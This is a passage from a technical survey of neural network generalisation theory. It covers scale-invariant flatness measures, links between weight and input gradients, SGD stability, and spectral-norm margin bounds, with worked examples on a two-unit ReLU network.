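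The theory is also incomplete. For deep linear networks with one output and d inputs, Liang and colleagues prove that functions with a Fisher–Rao norm of at most r have a Rademacher complexity of at most r√(d/n), whatever the width or depth. For ReLU networks, their bound has an extra term that measures how badly networks with a small product of spectral norms approximate those with a small Fisher–Rao norm. Liang and colleagues give no limit on the size of this term.

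### Relative flatness and scaled perturbations

Relative flatness keeps the curvature but multiplies it by the size of the weights. Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023) build a training penalty from it in *FAM*. For one chosen layer with weight matrix w, the simplified version is

‖w‖² · Tr(H_w),

where H_w is the block of the Hessian for that layer. Multiplying the layer by 10 raises ‖w‖² a hundredfold and lowers the trace of H_w by the same factor. For the loss ½(f − y)², the trace of H_w is the layer's share of the weight trace. The layer v of the two-unit network then has the value 2 · 4.5 = 9, and after rescaling it has 0.02 · 450 = 9.

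The full version separates the units that receive the layer's output. It sums ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · Tr(Hₛₜ) over all pairs of receiving units s and t, where wₛ holds the weights into unit s and Hₛₜ holds the second derivatives with respect to the two sets of weights. Rescaling a single receiving unit therefore leaves the sum unchanged, but rescaling a single unit that feeds the layer can still change it. For example, multiplying only the upper row of W by 10 and dividing only the first entry of v by 10 leaves the function the same but raises the value for v from 9 to about 404.

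Adilova and colleagues link relative flatness to generalisation using earlier work by Petzka and others, which splits the generalisation gap into how well the training data represent the distribution and how much the loss rises when small perturbations hit the chosen layer's input. Relative flatness describes only the second part, at a minimum and only if small changes to the representation don't change the correct label. The theory assumes that the training data represent the distribution well, though whether they do may be the harder question for large networks. Adilova and colleagues report that penalising relative flatness in the layer before the output improved accuracy on several image datasets but increased training time by up to 20% to 40%.

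A different remedy is to perturb each weight in proportion to its own size. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) trains networks to keep their loss low under these perturbations. The corresponding version of the weight trace sums w²(∂f/∂w)² over all weights w. Rescaling multiplies w by some factor and divides its derivative by the same factor, so each term stays the same, even if every hidden unit has its own factor. In the two-unit network, the sum is 10 at (1, 1) and 8 at (1, −1), for an average of 9.

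Weights equal to zero contribute nothing to this sum, even if changing them would strongly affect the output. At (1, 1), the two zero entries of W account for 2 of the 9 units of squared gradient but add nothing to the scaled version. Adilova and colleagues add that no theory connects ASAM's measure to generalisation.

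## How small weight gradients lead to small input gradients

Rescaling two layers of a ReLU network changes its weight trace but not its input trace, so neither trace determines the other. A small weight trace still limits the input trace, as long as the first layer's weights are not too large and the inputs are not too small.

### The first-layer inequality

Take a network with one output f and let z = W₁x be the result of its first matrix multiplication. Let u be the gradient of f with respect to z. Increasing the entry of W₁ in row i and column j by a small amount increases zᵢ by xⱼ times that amount, so the derivative of f with respect to this entry is uᵢxⱼ. The gradient with respect to W₁ is therefore the matrix G₁ = uxᵀ, whose Frobenius norm is ‖u‖·‖x‖. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀu, and its length is at most s₁‖u‖, where s₁ is the spectral norm of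 W₁. Both gradients contain u, and eliminating its length gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ s₁ · ‖G₁‖ / ‖x‖.

In the two-unit network, s₁ is 2 and both inputs have length √2. At (1, 1), ‖G₁‖ is 2, so the upper bound on the input gradient's length is 2.83, and its actual length is 2.24. At (1, −1), ‖G₁‖ is √2, and the bound and the actual length are both 2 because u = (1, 0) lies in the direction that W₁ᵀ stretches most.

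Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, square this inequality and average it over the training data. With m as the length of the shortest training input,

input trace ≤ (s₁²/m²) · (first layer's share of the weight trace) ≤ (s₁²/m²) · (weight trace).

For the two-unit network, these three numbers are 4.5, 6 and 15. If a network fits its training data exactly and the loss is ½(f − y)², the weight trace equals the trace of the Hessian. A flat minimum therefore has small input gradients at the training points, unless s₁/m is large.

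### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Ma and Ying also explain why training might favour a small weight trace. Suppose the weights differ from an exact fit by a small displacement δ, and let a be the weight gradient of the output at one training example. The output on that example is wrong by about a·δ, and a training step on it with learning rate h replaces δ by δ − h(a·δ)a. In the direction of a, this multiplies the displacement by 1 − h‖a‖². If ‖a‖² is greater than 2/h, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle at this fit.

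Stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of B examples for each step, so the analysis has to follow averages. Ma and Ying prove that if the average k-th power of the displacement, in a suitable sense, does not blow up, then every single weight j satisfies

average of aⱼ²ᵏ over the training examples ≤ 2ᵏ Bᵏ⁻¹ / hᵏ.

For k = 1 the limit is 2/h per weight, which is weak for a large network. With a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, it allows a weight trace of 20 million. The limit depends on the batch size only when k is at least 2. For k = 2, the limit on the average fourth power is 4B/h². Small batches therefore mainly rule out fits in which a few examples have very large gradients.

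In their experiments, the two traces were much more closely related than these limits require. They trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and batch sizes. The square roots of the two traces were strongly correlated, and larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to lower both.

### The transfer theorem

The first-layer argument works at any layer. Dherin and colleagues apply it to all of them at once in their transfer theorem. Let q be the vector that enters layer i, let W be the layer's weight matrix, and let u now be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's result before its nonlinearity. The weights and additive constants of the layer together have a squared gradient of ‖u‖²(1 + ‖q‖²). The input affects this layer only through q, so the length of the input gradient is at most ‖u‖ · s(W) · s(∇q), where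 s stands for the spectral norm and ∇q is the Jacobian of q with respect to the input. Dividing one by the other shows that layer i's squared weight gradient is at least Tᵢ²‖∇ₓf‖², where

Tᵢ = √(1 + ‖q‖²) / (s(W) · s(∇q))

is the layer's transfer function. Adding up all l layers gives

‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (squared weight gradient) / (T₁² + … + T_l²).

For a network with d inputs and k outputs, every Tᵢ has an extra factor of 1/√min(d, k).

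The two-unit network has no additive constants, so the 1 under the square root disappears. At (1, 1), T₁² is 0.5 and T₂² is 0.625, and at (1, −1) both are 0.5. The table compares the resulting limits on the squared input gradient.

| Input | Squared input gradient | Limit from the first layer's gradient | Limit from all weight gradients, T₁ only | Limit from all weight gradients, T₁ and T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
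| (1, 1) | 5 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

Counting all the weights loosens the inequality, but including the second transfer function makes up for most of this. The combined limit can never be lower than the best limit from a single layer's gradient, because a ratio of sums lies between the individual ratios. Its advantage is that it uses the whole weight trace, which training seems to restrain.

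The transfer functions change during training. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Munn and Barrett, 2021), which contains an earlier form of the theorem, notes that the layers' spectral norms start close to zero and tend to grow. Growing norms shrink the transfer functions, so a weight gradient of the same size puts a looser limit on the input gradient. As the transfer functions shrink, the limit on geometric complexity falls only if the weight trace falls by a larger factor than the sum of the squared transfer functions.

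### Implicit gradient regularisation

Gradient descent also restrains weight gradients long before it reaches a minimum, because it takes steps of finite size. One step moves the weights from θ to θ − h∇L. A continuous path that always follows −∇L ends up elsewhere after time h, at

θ − h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L + smaller terms,

where H is the Hessian. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the extra term equals h²/4 times the gradient of ‖∇L‖². A continuous path on the modified loss

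L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

cancels this term, so it stays much closer to the actual steps. For the loss ½θ² with θ = 1 and h = 0.1, the step ends at 0.9, the path on the original loss at 0.9048 and the path on the modified loss at 0.9003. Gradient descent thus behaves as if its loss contained a penalty on steep slopes, although nobody added one. This effect is known as implicit gradient regularisation.

The penalty concerns the loss gradient, while the transfer theorem needs the gradient of the output. Dherin and colleagues connect the two by expanding the penalty for a batch of B examples. Let εᵢ be the residual of output i, meaning the prediction minus the target. Then

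(h/4)‖∇L‖² = (h/4B) · (batch average of Σᵢ εᵢ²‖∇fᵢ‖²) + (h/4)(A + C).

The first term is a weight trace in which each output's squared gradient is scaled by its squared residual. A contains the inner products between the gradients of different outputs on the same example, and C contains those between the loss gradients of different examples.

These alignment terms can cancel the pressure on the weight trace. If two examples have loss gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the mean squared length of the gradients is 9, but their average is zero, so the penalty is zero too. The penalty also disappears once the network fits its training data, however large the weight trace is, because the residuals are then close to zero. The pressure therefore acts mainly early in training, when the errors are still large.

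### Learning rate, batch size and label noise

The first term of the penalty has strength h/B, which suggests that higher learning rates and smaller batches lower geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues observed this in ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10. All of the networks reached zero training loss, but higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Repeating most of their experiments with momentum and with Adam led to very similar conclusions.

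These results alone do not show that the penalty caused the change. In the same paper, Dherin and colleagues tested this more directly by adding the squared loss gradient of each batch to the training loss. Geometric complexity fell as they strengthened this explicit penalty. They also cite work in which full-batch training matched the accuracy of small-batch training once a similar explicit penalty replaced the implicit one.

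The expansion also suggests why noisy labels lowered geometric complexity in the experiments by Dherin and colleagues. If each training step adds fresh random noise of variance σ² to the labels in a least-squares problem, the average squared residual cannot fall below σ². The penalty therefore still includes a term of hσ²/(4B) times the weight trace after the network has fitted the clean labels. Dherin and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that label noise penalises the weight trace in least-squares training, and use the transfer theorem to extend the effect to the input gradients. Their experiments were classification tasks, however, so smaller logits may also have contributed to the drop in geometric complexity.

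### Large first layers, small inputs and shared weights

Rescaling does not change the limit that the first-layer inequality places on the input trace. For example, scaling the two-unit network by 10, as before, multiplies s₁ by 10 and divides G₁ by 10, so the limit stays at 6. But the limit from the whole weight trace rises from 15 to about 90,000.

Ma and Ying reply that ordinary training does not produce such networks, because it roughly preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In their Fashion-MNIST network, the spectral norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000. This modest growth made the limit for a given weight trace almost five times looser, because the inequality contains the square of the norm.

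Such changes can reverse the expected relationship. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) extended the inequality to several outputs and trained 100 networks for each of three combinations of architecture and dataset. They measured sensitivity as the average spectral norm of the input Jacobian. Among four-layer networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the upper bound correlated negatively with sensitivity, although the weight trace alone correlated positively. Most of the bound's looseness came from replacing the first layer's gradient with the gradient of all the weights. The bound that used only the first layer's gradient correlated positively with sensitivity.

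To get a more reliable limit, Chen and colleagues add up the output's sensitivity to the input of every layer, and bound this sum by

√(average of Σ s(Wₗ)²/‖qₗ‖²) · √(weight trace),

where the inner sum runs over the layers and qₗ is the input to layer l. The two sides correlated positively in all their experiments. But the sum no longer measures sensitivity to the network's input alone. In the two-unit network, the output's sensitivity to the hidden units is the length of v, which rescaling by 10 reduces from 1.41 to 0.14 without changing the function.

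Short inputs weaken the limit too. The limit contains the factor 1/m², where m is the length of the shortest training input, so a single nearly black picture can make the limit on the whole average very large. If every picture has length 10 except one of length 0.1, the factor is 10,000 times larger than without that picture. Chen and colleagues use the average of 1/‖x‖² instead, which is less extreme but still gives short inputs a lot of influence.

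Convolutional networks raise a more basic problem, because the proof treats every entry of W₁ as a separate weight. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position in an image, and their contributions to the gradient can cancel. For example, a layer might multiply two pixels by one shared weight w = 1, followed by output weights of 1 and −1, so that the output is x₁ − x₂. At the input (1, 1), the derivative with respect to w is zero and the derivatives with respect to the output weights are both 1, so the full weight gradient has length 1.41. The inequality would limit the length of the input gradient to 1, but it is 1.41. Chen and colleagues include convolutional layers in their theory, so this example contradicts it. The results on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are therefore evidence of a relationship that the theorems do not fully explain.

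Chen and colleagues also compared 181 pretrained vision transformers and found no correlation between sharpness and input sensitivity until they scaled the weight perturbations by the size of the weights and the sensitivity by the size of the input. After this scaling, sharper models were generally more sensitive, with clear exceptions among the MobileViT and FastViT families.

### Sharpness and the Jacobian during training

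The Hessian trace equals the weight trace only for squared loss and an exact fit, but most classifiers use cross-entropy and are far from a perfect fit for most of training. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, propose a looser rule for the whole of training. Their ansatz is that, under certain conditions, a larger input Jacobian causes greater sharpness, and lower sharpness causes a smaller input Jacobian. They measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the Jacobian by its largest spectral norm over a sample of training points.

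The argument starts from the observation that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian come mostly from its Gauss–Newton part, which contains only first derivatives of the network. Apart from zeros, this part has the same eigenvalues as

R (Σₗ KₗDₗDₗᵀKₗᵀ) Rᵀ.

Here Dₗ is the matrix of derivatives of layer l's output with respect to its own weights, Kₗ is the Jacobian of all the layers after it, and R is the square root of the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The matrices Kₗ are also factors of the input Jacobian, so the weight gradients and the input Jacobian should tend to grow together.

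The ansatz could explain progressive sharpening, the rise in sharpness that often occurs as deep networks train. A network starts out nearly constant and has to become steeper to produce different outputs for nearby inputs with different labels. MacDonald and colleagues tested this with label smoothing, which moves the targets closer together by mixing each one with equal probabilities for all classes. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent, more smoothing led to less growth in both the Jacobian and the sharpness.

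Other factors in the formula can make sharpness and the input Jacobian change by different amounts. R shrinks as a classifier becomes confident. When MacDonald and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy and no weight decay, its sharpness almost vanished, but its Jacobian and generalisation gap remained relatively large. Dₗ depends on the size of the layer's input. Moving the training inputs closer together made the Jacobian grow faster but did not necessarily increase sharpness, because the derivatives with respect to the weights shrank. No Kₗ includes the first layer's own Jacobian, so that layer can increase the input Jacobian without a matching rise in sharpness.

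For the same reasons, the Jacobian can keep growing after sharpness has stopped. In full-batch gradient descent, sharpness often rises to about 2/h and then hovers there, in a phase called the edge of stability. With two classes and a single training example, the sharpness of the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the logit's weight gradient, where p is the predicted probability. If that gradient doubles in length while p(1 − p) falls to a quarter of its value, the sharpness does not change, but the input gradient may also double.

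Training can also shrink the Jacobian without reducing sharpness. MacDonald and colleagues compared label smoothing, data augmentation, mixup (training on blends of two examples) and sharpness-aware minimisation. At least at moderate strengths, all four reduced the Jacobian norm, but only sharpness-aware minimisation reduced sharpness.

The one clear exception to the expected link between the Jacobian and generalisation was in ResNet-18 networks trained at the highest learning rate, where larger batches lowered the Jacobian norm but widened the generalisation gap. MacDonald and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian varied more between training points in these networks, but they did not measure this. Chen and colleagues found a related difference in a VGG-11, where the weight trace measured on test pictures rose during training instead of falling, and was highest for misclassified pictures.

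### Flatness after removing symmetries

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, handles rescaling by treating all weight settings connected by a symmetry as a single point in a new space, called a quotient. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, we can describe each hidden unit by the direction of its input weights and by its strength, which is the length of the input weight vector times the output weight. Rescaling the two-unit network leaves the units' directions at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their strengths at 2 and 1.

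Quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian in this space. For squared loss and an exact fit, it equals the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to the new coordinates. In the two-unit network, if changes in strength and in angle (in radians) count equally, the squared gradients are 7 at (1, 1) and 5 at (1, −1), so the quotient flatness is 6. Miyagawa proves that

input trace ≤ (s₁²c²/m²) · (quotient flatness),

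where the constant c limits how much larger the first layer's gradient can be than the quotient gradient. For the two-unit network the right-hand side is 12, compared with an input trace of 4.5. Removing the symmetry still leaves a choice of how to measure distance, since giving angles more weight than strengths would change the 6.

The same paper proves that the quotient flatness F is at most 2B/h, where B is the batch size and h the learning rate, at any exact fit where small random training steps do not increase the average squared displacement. Summing this stability condition over all directions gives 2F ≥ hF²/B, and dividing by F gives the limit. The proof does not use the symmetries, so the corresponding condition on ordinary training steps gives the same limit for the ordinary weight trace. With batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 400 regardless of the number of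 weights, while the limit of 2/h per weight allowed 20 million for a network with a million weights.

The theorem applies to training steps taken in the quotient space, though. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent updates the original weights, and its steps depend on how a network divides its scale between layers. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary training keeps quotient flatness below 2B/h.

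Miyagawa checked the results on small networks with one hidden layer. For a network with 10 hidden units, 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied the stability condition, and all 11 stayed within the limit, as the proof requires. The inequality for the input trace also held in all 28 networks that fitted a set of 25 training examples. In a typical run with 40 hidden units, quotient flatness rose during training, which means the minimum became sharper even with rescaling removed. The theory does not cover cross-entropy, and Miyagawa did not test it on deep networks.

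## Products of layer norms: how they bound both Jacobians and enter generalisation bounds

The first-layer inequality contains the spectral norm of a single layer. The product of all the layers' spectral norms limits how sensitive the output can be to small changes in any input. Theorists use this worst-case limit because they know how to bound the capacity of a class of networks with limited layer norms.

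### The input Jacobian

A ReLU network with L weight matrices has the input Jacobian

J(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is the 0/1 diagonal matrix that marks the open units at x. A matrix stretches any vector by at most its spectral norm, written s(W) here, and a D matrix only deletes coordinates, so it stretches nothing. Passing a vector through the whole chain therefore gives

s(J(x)) ≤ s(W₁) · s(W₂) · … · s(W_L).

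The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the product also bounds the function's Lipschitz constant, which *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the same bound for convolutional layers and for any nonlinearity that never increases distances. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖ is at least s(W), so the product of Frobenius norms is also an upper bound, and its square bounds the input trace.

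In the two-unit network, s(W) is 2 and the length of v is √2, so the spectral product is 2.83. The Frobenius product is √5 · √2, or 3.16. The true Lipschitz constant is 2.24. The spectral product is too high because W stretches the first coordinate most, while v responds most to equal changes in both hidden units. The spectral product would equal the Lipschitz constant only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

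This mismatch grows with depth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies networks of width N whose random weights have variance 2/N. At a fixed input, the D matrices behave as if each unit were open with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A layer followed by its D then preserves the squared length of a vector on average, since the weights double it and the closed units halve it. But a large matrix of these weights has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so ten layers have a spectral product of about 33,000, although they leave the length of a typical vector roughly unchanged. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) also constructs networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 while their spectral product exceeds 1.

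### The weight Jacobian

For the weights of layer l, let q be the vector that enters the layer and K the product of all the matrices after it. Changing W_l by a small matrix U changes the output by KUq, to first order, so the Jacobian with respect to this layer's weights has spectral norm s(K)·‖q‖. The later layers limit s(K), and the earlier ones limit how far the input can have grown on its way to layer l. Together,

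s(J_l(x)) ≤ ‖x‖ · (product of s(W_i) over all the other layers i).

Both inputs of the two-unit network have length √2. The upper bound on the gradient's length is 2 for W and 2.83 for v. The actual lengths are 2 and 2.24 at (1, 1), and 1.41 and 2 at (1, −1). Squaring and adding the bounds gives an upper bound of 12 on the weight trace. The actual trace, averaged over the two inputs, is 7.5.

Rescaling the network by 10 leaves the full spectral product at 2.83 but changes the bounds for the two layers to 0.2 and 28.3. These bounds should change, because the weight trace rises to about 450.

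### Dividing by the margin

Norms alone can't determine an error rate, because scaling up the last layer raises the norm product without changing any prediction.

Margins alone don't bound test error either. If the last layer of the network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels were multiplied by a million, its training margins would exceed any reasonable margin γ. A bound with the complexity term 1/(γ√n), where n is the number of training examples, would then put the test error near zero, even though the network does no better than chance. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this kind of rescaling to show that an unnormalised margin bound is invalid. For linear classifiers, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that the ratio of norm to margin is what matters.

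For deep networks, the norm in this ratio must be a product of layer norms. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies its output by cᴸ (*Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, 2022). The product of the L layer norms also grows by cᴸ, whereas the sum of squared weights grows by c².

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The spectral product kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth. The raw margins had similar distributions for true and random labels, but when Bartlett and colleagues divided them by a norm-based complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller than those for true labels.

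### Peeling off layers

The simplest of the three classical proofs extends the argument for linear functions. For weight vectors of length at most M, the best agreement with random signs ε₁, …, εₙ on the training inputs is (M/n)·‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this quantity over the signs. The cross terms in ‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖² average to zero, so if all inputs have length at most b, the complexity is at most Mb/√n.

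Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduce a deep network to this case one layer at a time. Let layer l have a Frobenius norm of at most M_l. The last layer behaves like a linear function, so maximising over its weights gives M_L times the length of the vector Σ εᵢ relu(Wzᵢ), where W is the weight matrix of the layer below and zᵢ is that layer's input for example i. The squared length is a sum over hidden units, and each unit's weight length factors out because relu(ct) = c·relu(t) for positive c. Since the sum of squared weights in W is bounded, the maximum is reached when a single unit has all the nonzero weights, so width doesn't enter the calculation.

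That unit's sum may be positive or negative, and allowing for both signs costs a factor of 2. Removing the ReLU then costs nothing more, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Each layer contributes its norm and a factor of 2, and the result is

2ᴸ · b · M₁M₂…M_L / √n.

This is an older bound by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro from 2015. For 20 layers, 2ᴸ is about a million.

Golowich and colleagues avoid most of this cost by peeling inside an exponential. For any random quantity Z and any λ > 0, the average of Z is at most (1/λ) ln E[exp(λZ)]. The factors of 2 now accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2ᴸ turns into L ln 2. A large λ shrinks this term but increases another one, which comes from the random variation of ‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖. With the best λ, the Rademacher complexity is at most

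b · (√(2L ln 2) + 1) · M₁M₂…M_L / √n.

For 20 layers, the factor in brackets is 6.3.

With two layers, b = √2 and a Frobenius product of 3.16, as in the two-unit network, the complexity is at most 11.9/√n. In the bound on the ramp loss, a margin of γ = 2 halves this and the standard theorem doubles it, so the two factors cancel. With 10,000 examples, the complexity term is about 0.12 for all two-layer ReLU networks with these norms, whatever their width.

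The bound's weakness is its product of Frobenius norms. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* considers matrices of rank r whose nonzero singular values are all 1. Each has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm √r, so the number of examples the bound requires for a network of L layers grows as r^L, which is a factor of ten billion for rank 10 and ten layers.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a version without the factor √L. Let M be the product of the Frobenius limits, and suppose that the spectral product is at least Γ. The ratio ‖W‖/s(W) is 1 for a matrix of rank one and larger for any other, and the ratios of all the layers multiply to at most M/Γ. If the network is deep enough, some layer must have a ratio close to 1 and be nearly of rank one. Replacing it by a matrix of exactly rank one hardly changes the function, but forces all information through a single number.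 Everything after that layer is a Lipschitz function of one variable, which has low complexity no matter how many layers compute it. Up to logarithms of n, the resulting bound for a margin γ is

(bM/γ) · √(ln(M/Γ)) / n^(1/4).

Depth no longer appears explicitly in this bound, but halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much. The bound is also small only if M stays limited as layers are added. Golowich and colleagues call this assumption quite restrictive in practice, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer makes M equal to 2ᴸ.

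### Covering a class with finitely many networks

Bartlett and colleagues keep the spectral product and account for the other properties of the matrices separately. Their proof approximates an infinite class by a finite one. A cover at scale ε is a finite list of output patterns such that every network in the class produces outputs within ε of some pattern on the list. The logarithm of the list's length then plays the same role as ln M in the bound for a class of M functions.

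We start with one layer, with weight matrix A and a data matrix X whose rows are the layer's inputs. Let a be the (2,1) norm of Aᵀ, which is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. Maurey's lemma expresses the layer's output as an average of simple patterns from a fixed list. If we draw k patterns at random and average them, the error is about a‖X‖/√k, so k = a²‖X‖²/ε² patterns are enough for an error of ε. For matrices with at most h rows and columns, the list has at most 2h² patterns, so there are at most (2h²)ᵏ such averages, and the logarithm of their number is at most k ln(2h²).

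In the whole network, an error made in layer i grows by at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms, and the data entering layer i have grown by at most the product of the earlier ones. Let cᵢ be the product of all the spectral norms times aᵢ/s(Aᵢ), and let eᵢ be the error that layer i may contribute to the final output. The bound on the network's log covering number is then proportional to the sum of cᵢ²/eᵢ². For a total error of ε, this sum is smallest when each eᵢ is proportional to cᵢ^(2/3), and its value is then (Σ cᵢ^(2/3))³/ε². This explains the unusual exponents in the final formula.

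A standard calculation adds up the prices of finer and finer covers to bound the Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training points with margin γ or less, plus a term of order

‖X‖R/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

up to logarithmic factors. Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs, at most b√n, and R is the spectral complexity

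R = (product of all s(Aᵢ)) · (Σ (‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / s(Aᵢ))^(2/3))^(3/2).

The bound holds for all values of γ at once, so one can choose γ after training.

The Mᵢ are reference matrices that one must fix before seeing the data. They may be zero, the initial weights or, for a residual network, the identity. For the two-unit network with zero as the reference, the correction factor is 3.51 and R is 9.93. If training had started from the identity matrix for W and (1, 1) for v, those could be the references. Only one entry differs from them, by 1, so the correction would fall to 0.5 and R to 1.41. The spectral product is 2.83 in both cases because the references affect only the correction.

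### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar formula by a shorter route. They start from a version of the weight-Jacobian inequality for perturbations of finite size. Add a matrix U_l to each weight matrix W_l, with s(U_l) at most s(W_l)/L. At every layer, the error so far grows by at most (1 + 1/L)·s(W_l), and the layer adds a new error of at most s(U_l) times the length of its input. Since (1 + 1/L)ᴸ is always below e ≈ 2.72, the output changes by at most

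e · b · (product of all s(W_l)) · Σ s(U_l)/s(W_l).

Without the factor e, this bound is the sum of the first-order bounds for the separate layers. For example, increasing both diagonal entries of W by 0.1 in the two-unit network changes the output at (1, 1) from 3 to 3.2. The first-order bound on this change is exactly 0.2, and the full bound, with the factor e, is 0.54.

The margin makes it possible to transfer the PAC-Bayes guarantee from the noisy network to the trained one. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise moves every output by less than γ/4 at every allowed input. The difference between two class scores then changes by less than γ/2. If the original network misclassifies a point, the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 there, and if the original has a training margin above γ, the noisy one keeps a margin above γ/2. Restricting the noise to the harmless half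 of its distribution roughly doubles the divergence KL at most. The error of the original network is therefore at most its share of training points with margin γ or less, plus

4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

What remains is to choose the noise. Because rescaling between layers doesn't change a ReLU network's function, Neyshabur and colleagues first give all layers the same spectral norm β. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² and no layer has more than h units, then with probability at least 1/2 the noise matrices of all L layers have spectral norms of at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). Substituting this into the perturbation inequality shows that σ may be as large as roughly

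γ / (42 · L · b · β^(L−1) · √(h ln(4Lh))).

The prior distribution P is Gaussian with the same variance and centred at zero, so KL is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². A larger margin permits more noise and so lowers KL, while a larger spectral product forces the noise down. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the excess error is at most of the order

(bL/γ) · √(h ln(Lh)/n) · (product of all s(W_l)) · √(Σ ‖W_l‖²/s(W_l)²).

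Because σ depends on β, which comes from the trained weights, the proof covers a grid of β values in advance, which adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

### Depth, width and sample size

With the norms and the margin held fixed, all three bounds fall as 1/√n. They depend on depth and width partly through the norms, so they are easiest to compare on specific matrices. The table compares them for ten layers, each with a 100 × 100 weight matrix of spectral norm 1, and with b/γ = 1. It gives each bound multiplied by √n, without constants or logarithms. The last column gives the same quantity for the parameter-counting bound √(PL/n).

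| Every layer is | Peeling | Covering | PAC-Bayes | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orthogonal (stretches all directions equally) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3,162 | 3,162 | 1,000 |
| of rank one, all units equally strong | 3.2 | 316 | 316 | 1,000 |
| of rank one, a single active unit | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | 1,000 |

For orthogonal layers, none of the norm bounds improves on a bound based on the number of parameters. Neyshabur and colleagues argue more generally that norm-based bounds can beat the VC bound only when the weights have special structure, such as low rank or many inactive units. The peeling bound is the most sensitive to rank, and is tighter when the rank is low.

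The covering bound is never worse than the PAC-Bayes bound, up to logarithmic factors, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge. This is because the (2,1) norm is at most √h times the Frobenius norm, with equality when all units have weight vectors of the same length, as in the first two rows. Neyshabur and colleagues' first version did better on dense weights than the original bound of Bartlett and colleagues, who then replaced the sum of absolute weights with the smaller (2,1) norm. The PAC-Bayes proof is still simpler and easier to modify.

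Both bounds get weaker with depth, even when the norm product stays constant. If the reference matrices are zero, each ratio in the correction terms is at least 1, so the covering bound is at least of order √(L³/n) and the PAC-Bayes bound is at least of order √(L³h/n). Ignoring constants, with 50,000 examples the covering bound becomes vacuous at about 37 layers, and the PAC-Bayes bound at about 8 layers if the width is 100.

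Later bounds weaken some of these dependences but strengthen others. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that does not depend on width and uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer, with spectral norms for the rest. However, it builds on a result for a simpler class in which the number of examples grows exponentially with the squared norm divided by the squared accuracy. For transformers with layers of limited rank, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reduces the depth factor from Cᴸ·L^(3/2), for a constant C, to √L. The paper notes that this comparison does not guarantee a smaller bound for every network.

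Two other bounds depend less on the product. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* raises the spectral product to the power p/(p + 2), where p can be chosen between 0 and 2 after training. With p = 2, a product of 1,000 contributes a factor of about 32. As p approaches 0, the product drops out and the bound depends on the width and rank of each layer instead. Similarly, for sparse weights, Nong and Ledent split each matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they control by a norm. In the limit, their bound is of order √(L/n) times the square root of the number of non-zero weights. If 99% of the weights in the table's network were zero, the 1,000 in the last column would become 100.

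### Noise shaped by the weight Jacobian

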